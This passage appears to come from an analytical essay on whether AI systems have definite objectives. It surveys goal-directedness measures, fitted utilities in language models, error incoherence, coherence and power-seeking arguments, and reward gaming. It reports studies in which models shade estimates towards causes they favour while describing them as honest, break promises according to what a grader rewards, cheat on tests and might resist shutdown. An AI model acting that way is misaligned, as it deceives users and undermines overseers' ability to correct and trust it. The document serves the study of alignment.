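A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but the cheese doesn't affect where it goes. A mouse that avoids the cheese gets the maximum score because β can be negative, so one has to check the sign of β to tell whether a system seeks an outcome or avoids it.

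If nobody knows which utility to test, a program can search a class of utilities for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the region from one square to four and calculated the optimal policy each time. The policy's score for the real reward fell, because many policies do well on an easy task, which makes success weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the reward. Its score for the best-fitting utility stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its behavior better than the real reward did.

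The score depends heavily on which variables the analyst chooses. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions, which is the trivial objective again, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. The score also covers only the situations in which the system acted, so it could not distinguish between the two goals that fit CoinRun's default levels. It also cannot always separate a final goal from the steps towards it. If a system can affect next week's state only through tomorrow's, it scores at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's.

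### An objection to any such score

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because a goal can be described at many levels of detail. A mouse in a corridor with one piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. Adding a condition to a goal always produces another goal, and the mouse would make the same movements under all of these goals.

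Another reason is that agents affect each other. In the paper's example, two mice smell the same cheese, watch each other and move at the same time. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and a bluff depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. The causal diagram therefore contains a loop, which the measure's formulas do not allow. Game theory can handle such loops, but the analyst must first assume that the mice are either cooperating or competing, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

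Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a score describes the fit between a system and somebody's model of it, rather than a property of the system alone. They also point out that in a maze without cheese, every strategy is equally good, so an animal seeking cheese looks like one that is wandering. This second point is weak because the measure gives both animals a score of zero, and their movements contain no evidence either way.

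The other points are right, but the measure is still more useful than the conclusion suggests. Two observers who agree on the variables and the utility will both get 0.19 for the first mouse. They can then move the cheese to a new corridor and check whether the prediction holds, and it may well fail. An experimenter can also address granularity by putting out olives beside the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if people state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings.

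No series of experiments can reduce the candidate objectives to one. Each test rules out some, but others that differ only in untested situations remain. This matters little to a zookeeper deciding where to put an animal's food, but it is a problem for a developer who needs to know what a system will do in a situation too dangerous to test.

### Probes for goals

Researchers can look for evidence of an objective inside a network as well as in its behaviour. One tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact from the network's internals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Their explanation is that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. They may be right, but they tested only raw weights, and a network's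 activity while it runs might still reveal its task.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal activity alongside its behaviour. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, complete text maps of mazes from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. About 97% of its moves were optimal in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time.

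When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The objective "reach the goal square" therefore predicts the model's behavior well but not completely.

They then trained probes on the model's activity just before it started to reason. The better kind of probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of the squares, and its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average. This gave the researchers a rough map of the maze as the model seemed to represent it, which they used to recheck the model's bad moves. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. On this evidence, many of the failures came from an inaccurate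 representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal, a distinction nobody could have drawn from behaviour alone.

Some of that agreement may be luck, because in an open maze two of the four moves are often equally good. The model's moves also fit the real maze slightly better than the decoded map, with about 87% optimal in the real maze and 82.5% in the decoded map. Other probes decoded the model's plans. After the model had reasoned, they predicted its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but they rarely recovered more than a few moves in a row.

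The causal evidence is weaker. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, so it is not clear that the model uses the information where the probes found it. The prompt also told the model where to go, and a probe could presumably locate the goal square just as well if the prompt had told the model to stay away from it.

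### Stable utilities in language models

Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, but its choices might fit one anyway. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility with some random variation to every outcome. If outcome x has mean utility μₓ and variance σₓ², the chance of choosing it over y is

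Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. With means of 1 and 0 and variances of 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes were circular less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Utilities also helped predict answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, with the largest models naming their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were ones no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

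These choices had no consequences for the model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences over which questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67. But several models strongly favoured whichever option stood in a certain position, which by itself produces circular preferences. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for professional tasks, and the latter is not statistically significant.

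Models chose the shorter of two versions of a task more often when the task was dull, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that they would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues note that training often rewards models for doing tedious work, so the reward does not obviously explain these results.

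Values can also affect answers when nobody asks for a choice. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models shifted their estimates at least somewhat towards the side that favoured the good cause. In one run, the good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. The model lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while the summary of its reasoning kept describing the estimate as honest. In an exploratory test, models also put more effort into a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Betley and colleagues say that the biases are often small, and they do not assume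 that a model pursues these values everywhere.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an experiment that used a model's own utilities as incentives. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94.4% of choices that they had held back from the fitting. Then they asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who could not see the incentive compared pairs of texts:

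| Comparison | First text judged better |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Explicit plea for effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have done better work. So although the ranking predicts the models' choices between outcomes almost perfectly, it had no measurable effect on their effort towards those outcomes.

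This does not quite contradict the giraffe experiment, where the model could secure the good outcome by writing a different number. In the competition, it had to outdo other entries and trust the sponsor. The drop in quality for harmful outcomes also shows that consequences can affect how well the model does the work. But if the model maximized a single utility function across situations, the effect should also have appeared in the first row.

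A model's measured preferences can also change with the task and the wording. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences from questionnaire-style tasks with preferences inferred from strategic games. Every model gave the environment a high weight in the questionnaires, but the weights inferred from the games were much lower. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) presented the same voting problem to 82 models in two logically equivalent wordings. The models chose one of the options 4.3% of the time under one wording and 68.8% under the other. No utility over outcomes can explain that difference, because the outcomes were the same. Mazeika and colleagues average over the order of the options, which removes the effect of order from the fitted utilities but not from the model's behaviour in a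 particular conversation.

The evidence so far indicates only that large models have tendencies consistent enough to predict further choices of the same type, and that some of these tendencies carry over into advice and estimates. Researchers have to test each tendency separately to find out how far it carries over.

Unstable preferences could come from a stable rule. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes an agent that sets its own goals and prefers those where it expects to do better than it has predicted. Once it has learned to solve a maze, it no longer exceeds its predictions there, so it moves on. If an observer repeatedly asked this agent to rank mazes, the rankings would change as it learned, even though the rule behind them stayed the same. Finding such a rule would require studying how preferences change with experience, which a single round of choices cannot show.

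### Consistent and scattered errors

Instead of looking for the objective behind a model's successes, one can ask whether its failures have a direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times and split their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so it lies between 0 and 1.

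Suppose two models estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. One always answers 110, and the other answers 90 half the time and 110 half the time.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Scattered | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

When two models are equally wrong on average, a user can correct the one whose errors are scattered by averaging many of its answers, but averaging doesn't help with one that makes the same error every time.

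Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question in most experiments. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family on science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, where an answer is a set of probabilities, they used a version of the formula based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

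error = KL(correct answer‖average forecast) + average of KL(average forecast‖single forecast)

For the software repairs, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed and compared the record with a perfect one.

Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions, for every task and every leading model the researchers measured. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer half was still much more incoherent, though about equally accurate. This does not prove that longer reasoning causes incoherence, since a model may reason longer on the attempts where its reasoning has become confused. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made most of them slightly more consistent. Averaging answers helped more, and with o4-mini the variance was inversely proportional to the number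 of answers averaged.

The effects of scale were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a simple function. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

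Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that they measure the share of error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly "incoherent", and a rock is perfectly coherent. Another critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding but argues that the single figure mixes failures with different causes and remedies.

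A more basic limit is that bias can be measured only against a target that someone has chosen. If the target in the example above were 110, perhaps because the models' real aim is to please a client who hopes for that number, the consistent model would make no error. The scattered model would have a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 100, so its error-incoherence would fall from 1 to 0.5 even though its answers are the same.

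Consistency is also an imperfect test for a goal. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, compares an error-incoherence of 0 to classic misalignment, but a model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time probably has a false belief rather than a hidden aim. A goal can also produce inconsistent behaviour. Late in its training, o3 usually kept or broke its promise according to what it believed its grader rewarded. Across runs with both beliefs, it broke the promise 48% of the time, which looks random if the beliefs are ignored.

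Hägele and colleagues expect consistent errors to dominate where the training objective is badly specified, and they believe their tasks mostly avoided this problem. They did not measure cheating by models trained on flawed rewards. The leading models they tested date from 2025, and there seems to be no published replication on newer ones, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds for current systems that work on a task for hours.

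### Four questions for each kind of system

Whether a system has an objective breaks down into four questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. Does its training have a loss or reward? Do the training updates move the system toward lower loss or higher reward? Does the system search among options when it runs? Does one objective, stated in advance, predict what it does in new situations?

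| System | Training loss or reward? | Does the update climb it? | Search at run time? | Does one objective predict new behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient agent | Yes | Often, but the common variant need not | No | Sometimes; "get the coin" failed for CoinRun |
| Generative adversarial network | Two, opposed | Each network's own update does; the joint one need not | No | No single one |
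| Text predictor | Yes | Yes | No | Only on text like its training data |
| Language model fine-tuned on rewards | Yes | Roughly, depending on the algorithm | Not usually | Partly, and it varies with context |
| Diffusion model without guidance | Yes | Yes | No | No; it samples from a distribution |
| Diffusion model with guidance | For the network, not for the guidance | For the network | No | No; the tilted distribution mispredicts it |
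| Feedback controller | No | Does not apply | No | A cost may fit, but adds little to the rule itself |
| Behaviour tree | No | Does not apply | No | No; its ordered conditions do |
| Safety filter | Not in the standard version | Does not apply | Yes | Yes, for its corrections only |
| MuZero | Yes, a sum of three errors | Yes, though the search keeps changing the targets | Yes | Largely, within its game and with enough search |
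| Robot directed by a language model | Yes, part by part | Varies by part | Not over scored plans | None identified |
| τ0-VLA | Yes, part by part | Varies by part | When the first suggestion is uncertain | Partly; a later network can override the search |

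## Safety arguments that assume an objective

Most general arguments about dangerous AI describe what a system would do if it maximized some objective. Christiano's induction over benign agents and the equilibrium assumption in debate depend on particular training schemes, but the following five arguments are meant to apply much more widely. Each has a premise that requires a definite objective, and each can be restated as a weaker claim without that premise.

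### Coherence arguments

Coherence arguments try to show that any sufficiently advanced agent will act as an expected-utility maximizer, however its developers trained it. They have two premises:

- An agent that does not act as if it maximized expected utility will sometimes pay for something it could have had for free.
- Advanced agents will avoid such losses.

The first premise requires a definite objective, because it implies that only a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes protects an agent from these losses.

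The usual argument for it is a money pump. Suppose the person with circular preferences among an apple, a banana and chocolate will pay a cent for each swap they prefer. They swap the apple for chocolate, the chocolate for a banana and the banana for an apple, and end up with the apple again, three cents poorer. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson also requires such an argument to show that the agent would lose in this way even if it knew which offers were coming.

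Preferences can also be incomplete. *There are no coherence theorems* describes an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and would still have none if a dollar were added to either. No utility function can represent preferences with such a "preferential gap".

Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for this case. The agent owns the egg and can swap it for the album. It can then swap the album and a dollar for the egg. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they cost it a dollar.

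*There are no coherence theorems* objects that nothing forces the agent to make both swaps. The agent can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After swapping the egg for the album, it would then refuse to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar.

This rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent turns down A to choose between B and C later, which it would not do if both were worse than A. The rule could conflict with the agent's preferences only if the agent prefers B to C, and the rule excludes B as worse than A but allows C. But C would then also be worse than A, so the agent would not have turned down A. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

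The theorems cited for the first premise do not fill the gap. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem identifies which preferences a utility function can represent, but does not mention losses. The complete class theorem concerns avoidable losses but assumes complete preferences, as do Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that a formal choice rule Petersen gave in 2023 protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

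A defender can reply that an agent following such a rule will still look like a utility maximizer to anyone who sees only its choices. That may be true of each agent separately, but two copies with the same preferences can make choices that no single utility function fits. One copy might give up the egg for the album minus a dollar, and the other might give up the album for the egg minus a dollar. An observer could therefore find the function that fits a copy only after seeing its choices, which makes that function a trivial objective.

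The argument is hard to apply to language models. Rewording a voting problem was enough to change many models' choices. Someone who controlled the wording and could charge for each change might profit from such a model, but few people try to do this during ordinary training.

Preference data can also hide incompleteness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who compare answers for training usually have to pick one, even if they find the two incomparable. The test used by Mazeika and colleagues has the same limitation, because it makes a model choose between two outcomes.

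An experimenter could look for gaps by adding a dollar to each option in turn. Suppose a model picks the egg and the album equally often, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't change this, even though the model nearly always prefers each item with a dollar to the same item without one. A utility with random variation, like the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted, cannot reproduce this pattern. The variation would have to be small for the model to prefer the extra dollar so consistently, but then adding the dollar would shift at least one of the comparisons between egg and album.

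The best repair is to claim that training will tend to remove a particular avoidable loss if it repeatedly punishes that loss. This does not imply full coherence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes expected-utility maximization but doubts that optimization pressure would produce it by eliminating sure losses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that exact maximization is intractable and that its drawbacks may outweigh its benefits, so an agent with limited computing power could do better by tolerating some inconsistency.

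### Power-seeking

According to the argument from power-seeking, an agent will usually do better at its final goal, whatever that is, if it stays switched on, has resources and keeps its options open. Capable agents with many different goals will therefore tend to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presented the first formal theory of this idea.

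They assume a finite environment whose state the agent can see, rewards that depend on the state, and an agent that follows an optimal policy. The last assumption needs a definite objective, since a policy can be optimal only for some reward. They define the power of a state s as

(1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the best discounted return available from s, R(s) is the reward for being there now, and the average runs over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the part that the agent can no longer influence.

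Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 0.50, the average of one random number. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either, its power is 0.67, the average of the higher of two random numbers. If it can stay in one of them but only pass through the other, its power is 0.59.

The theorems then count reward functions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes: dying at once, reaching a cherry and reaching an apple. Of the six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, two make dying best and four make surviving best. In general, if one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another, then for any reward function, at least half of the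 ways to reshuffle its rewards favour the larger set, not counting ties.

Turner and Tadepalli also showed that the agent does not have to be optimal. They consider any procedure that turns settings, such as a reward function, into a choice. The procedure is retargetable from dying to surviving if a fixed reshuffling of any settings that make it favour dying makes it favour surviving instead. If n different reshufflings do this without ever producing the same settings twice, at least n times as many settings make the procedure favour surviving as dying.

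Many procedures meet this condition, including one that picks an outcome at random. A learner that tries actions, estimates their rewards and keeps the best also meets it, but a procedure that always chooses death does not. For reinforcement learning, the condition applies to the training process. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an older algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, whatever rewards the designers give for items in that room or others, so changing those rewards cannot redirect it to other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli expect algorithms that explore better to be easier to redirect, and so to produce more power-seeking agents.

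The later theorem can apply to a language model even if nobody knows its objective, because developers can redirect the model with rewards and users can redirect it with instructions. But the theorem covers only how often an outcome occurs, not how much effort the system makes to reach it. The random chooser survives in Pac-Man two thirds of the time, but it would not look for another path if someone blocked the one it was on. The theorem also gives every reshuffling equal weight, whereas developers choose rewards with some care, as both papers acknowledge.

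In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the theorems support a tendency to avoid shutdown, which is far weaker than a tendency to disempower humanity. Thorstad adds that money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things.

Thorstad's second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If shutdown is one of five final states where an agent can stay, it is best for a patient agent in a fifth of the reshufflings. If developers replace it with 96 states in which the agent counts sheep, Dreamland is best in 96 out of 100 reshufflings. Either developers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would treat the 96 states much like a single shutdown state, which would mean that counting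 states was never a good guide to behaviour.

Finally, Thorstad questions why reshuffled goals should matter. A person who helps an old lady across the street could have valued robbing her or committing many other crimes instead, but this does not make their kindness a lucky accident. Whether an AI could easily have had other goals depends on its training, which the theorems do not model. This is the most damaging of the three objections, although it gives no reason to think that training produces good goals.

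Later work accepts part of this criticism. Tarsney defends a general version of the claim, in which agents can have any utility over final outcomes, but proves that one cannot rank some options by power without knowing the agent's goals. He expects the claim to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI's incentive to avoid human override does not depend on a distribution over goals, but concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to make a prediction.

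*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind a related result by Thornley, including that an agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and that the agent plans by working backwards from the end. An agent that meets all the assumptions prevents shutdown if it expects to do more good while running, and causes shutdown if it expects the opposite. These assumptions may not describe several language models in the tests of revealed preferences, which favoured whichever option appeared in a certain position.

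Even without assuming an objective, we can still argue that systems trained towards many different results will often learn to use the means that most of those results require. How strongly they do so should depend on what is scored in training. A text predictor is scored on each token immediately, so its training does little to reinforce preparatory steps in the world. An agent that gets its only reward at the end of a week-long project has to learn many such steps.

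### Outer and inner alignment

Researchers often divide alignment into two tasks. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that would give the designers what they want if a system maximized it. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to adopt that objective. If both succeed, the argument goes, the system will do what its designers want. The argument assumes that training has a definite objective and that the trained system also has one to compare with it.

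The division works well in some cases. Thorstad describes a system that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and was rewarded based on the red brick's height when the system let go of it. The system learned to stand the red brick on end instead. The objective was wrong and the system did well on it, so this was a failure of outer alignment.

Other failures are harder to classify. Thorstad also describes an agent that learned to chop down trees as quickly as possible where they were plentiful, and then deforested environments where they were scarce. If its reward counted trees over a long period, the objective was reasonable and the agent failed to learn restraint. If the reward counted only the next few trees, the agent did what the objective rewarded. Someone who sees only the deforestation cannot tell which happened, though someone who can read the reward function may be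 able to.

For some systems, even reading the code to find the training objective is not enough to predict behavior. The common policy gradient variant can train an agent towards the worst policy even if the reward is exactly what the designers want and the agent has no rival goal. The fault is in the update rule, which is separate from both specifying the reward and preventing rival goals. Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns from the same rewards for the same actions. In a diffusion model, users can change the results by increasing the guidance strength, without changing the training objective or the network.

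Turner and Tadepalli speculate that highly capable agents may come to optimize internally represented goals, and that different rewards would train different goals. If so, inner alignment would be a well-defined task.

Thorstad doubts that either kind of failure would become catastrophic in language models, because they understand instructions and morality much better than simple game-playing agents do. GPT-4o said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and gave sensible reasons. It also explained why an agent should not collect keys and ignore the chests they open. These answers show that a model can recognize a bad plan when someone describes it, but not that it will avoid the plan while working on a task. In the maze experiments, gpt-oss-20b sometimes picked up a useless key, and models that can explain why cheating is wrong have cheated on many tests. None of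 this behaviour comes close to a catastrophe, so it does not refute Thorstad's point about severity, but a model's answers about hypothetical cases are weak evidence for that point.

The best repair replaces the two objectives with two questions about behaviour: whether training rewards the behaviour the designers want in the situations it covers, and whether the system still behaves acceptably in other situations. Developers can investigate both without knowing whether the network contains an objective, but they lose the promise that success at two separate tasks would guarantee safety everywhere.

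### Reward gaming

Skalse and colleagues precisely defined reward gaming, also called reward hacking. A proxy reward is "hackable" with respect to the true reward if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

The definition compares policies, so it applies whether the trained system is a network of habits with no objective or an explicit planner. It requires only the designers to have an objective, in the form of a true reward that ranks every policy.

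Consider again the owner who cares equally about three rooms, but who now rewards a robot for cleaning either the attic or the bedroom. If the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room, this proxy is unhackable. But suppose the robot can also act at random:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen, and the attic half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |

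The proxy favours the first policy and the owner would prefer the second, so the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is nearly unavoidable. If all policies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy that is not constant can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does. To see why, suppose the two rewards agree on which policies are best and worst. The robot can toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which of the two to follow, and changing the weight produces every level of reward in between. Some third policy might be as good as a 60% chance of the best policy and a 40% chance of the worst by the true reward, but only as good as a 40% chance of the best and a 60% chance of the worst by the proxy. Switching from this policy to a fair coin then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

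Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help. For any finite set of policies that behave differently, some useful unhackable proxy exists, but a designer may not naturally choose it.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if some policy scores low on the proxy but very high on the true reward, even if training would never find that policy. For example, a proxy for dishwashing could count as hackable because a policy that solves climate change would score low on it, although an agent trained to wash dishes is unlikely to learn that policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring small disagreements between the two rewards, or weighting each disagreement by how likely training is to encounter it. They also recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, and having developers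 validate the policy before deployment.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how a small error in a reward can do great harm. In its example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and choose them for her health. An assistant that cannot tell which reason is hers will keep cooking vegetables even when it should look for healthier ice cream.

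Their formal example has three states. The agent waits in the first, where it earns nothing and has a small chance of moving on at each step. The second costs 1, and the agent can either stay there or continue. The third gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the start. Suppose the chance of moving on is 1%, the large reward is 100, and a proxy mistakenly gives 5 for the second state:

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
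|---|---|---|
| Keep going round | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the second state | −1 | 5 |

The second state is valuable only because it leads to the third, but the proxy assigns it value of its own. Maximizing the proxy then produces the worst possible result, even though the error is only 6 points and success is worth 100. Marklund and colleagues proved that even slightly mixing reward with expected future reward can cause this when the final reward is large and the wait is long.

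Common methods of learning rewards from people introduce this error. People tend to prefer a situation because of what it will lead to, but the algorithm assumes they are judging only what has already happened. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single steps and judge partly by expected future reward, the algorithm learns the value of each state instead of its reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder because climbing it was progress towards a key.

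This also suggests a second reason why a system might resist shutdown, besides the usual power-seeking argument that survival is useful for other goals. Suppose its user wants it to shut down, and it earns some proxy reward for each step in that direction. It may then stay on so that it can keep earning reward for approaching shutdown without reaching it.

Both analyses become harder to apply if the designers have no definite true reward. A person may find two answers incomparable, or value vegetables partly for their taste and partly for their effects. The best response is to look for changes that everyone involved would consider worse. If a model's reward rises while its accuracy on mathematics falls, as happened when Kenton and colleagues trained one without a critic, people can tell that training has gone wrong without a complete ranking of policies.

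### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent the system's decision, events in the world and the system's utility, and its arrows show which nodes affect which others. Researchers use these diagrams to find out what a system might have an incentive to change. Skalse and colleagues list this approach among possible alternatives to relying on reward optimization alone.

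When a system makes a single decision, it can benefit from controlling a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the system's utility. Suppose a program recommends articles and its utility is the number of clicks. The articles affect readers' opinions, and those opinions affect what readers click on, so the program may benefit from changing them. If the utility instead counts the clicks that a separate model predicts from readers' original opinions, there is no such path, and the program can't benefit from changing their opinions.

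The utility node requires a definite objective. For a recommender that searches for the articles with the most predicted clicks, the obvious choice is predicted clicks, but a text predictor has no obvious choice because nobody computes its loss while it is writing for a user. An analyst could still draw a utility node for accuracy, but this would assume what the diagram is supposed to help us discover.

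One repair is to draw the diagram for training rather than for the finished system, with the training signal replacing the utility. For a model trained on old text, no arrow runs from its forecasts to the text, so training cannot reward it for influencing events. If developers later train it on news that people wrote after reading its forecasts, the diagram gains a path from the forecasts to the training text. Bengio and colleagues' requirement that updates depend only on fixed data rules out such paths.

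Even this diagram can mislead if it leaves out the update rule. In the two-state example, a diagram of rewards shows a path from the first action to the reward, but with a discount factor of 0 the common variant of the policy gradient never reinforces that action. A path to the reward shows an influence that training could reinforce, but whether it does depends on the update rule. Neither the path nor the update rule shows which goal the trained system will pursue, as CoinRun demonstrated.

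### Harm without an objective

Even if these arguments are weaker for systems without a definite objective, such systems are not necessarily safe. A system can do harm without aiming at anything, as a bridge does when it collapses.

A system can cause harm through inconsistent mistakes even if it has no objective. Research on error incoherence suggests that averaging several answers removes much of this kind of error, but users cannot average an action that has already happened. Testing would probably catch an agent that deleted a customer's database every time. An agent that does so in one run out of 1,000, for no consistent reason, has about a 90% chance of passing 100 tests without a failure. Over 1,000 real tasks, it has about a 63% chance of deleting at least one database.

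Selection can also produce behaviour that looks purposeful. Skalse and colleagues cite a circuit that evolved to pick up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. The circuit had no goal, but the selection process kept whatever scored well. Companies can select among chatbots in the same way. Suppose 1% of users have a version that flatters them, and the ratio of its users to all other users grows by 50% each month. After a year, 57% of users have the flattering version. This can happen even if the chatbot has no goal of keeping its users and no manager wants it to flatter them.

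A predictor can cause harm, even if it only continues text, when someone connects it to a program that acts on its output. Tarsney notes that language models are not particularly agentic by themselves but can become part of systems that are. For example, a user states a goal, the model writes a plan, and a program carries out the plan and reports the results.

A program could repeatedly use a text predictor to generate a trader's likely next trade, and then make that trade. After a few losses, the record resembles those of traders who chase their losses, so the predictor may give a high probability to doubling the stake. If the first stake is £1,000 and the program loses five times, doubling the stake each time, it loses £31,000. Neither the predictor nor the program compares possible outcomes, and the predictor might be perfectly accurate about what such a trader would do.

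Lacking an objective still removes some dangers, because a system that does not pursue a result across many steps has no reason to hide its mistakes or get around a safeguard. But developers need evidence that the system pursues no such result, and they also need protection against accidents. Invariance proofs for safety filters help because they cover any controller, with or without an objective, as long as their assumptions about the world hold.

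### Evidence for the surviving claims

Once we restate the five arguments as claims about training and selection, experiments can test them. Each requires different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Training removes avoidable losses that it repeatedly punishes | Sequences of trades with real costs, in several wordings, at successive stages of training |
| Training for varied results teaches means that most of them share | Systems trained on a realistic range of tasks, with a measure of how much each gives up to keep resources or stay on |
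| Rewarding good behaviour in training leads to good behaviour elsewhere | Independent checks of rewarded behaviour, followed by tests in which cues that used to go together come apart |
| Strong training on a flawed reward eventually makes results worse | A separate measure of quality, recorded throughout training |
| Training reinforces an influence only if it affects the update | Pairs of systems trained with and without that path |

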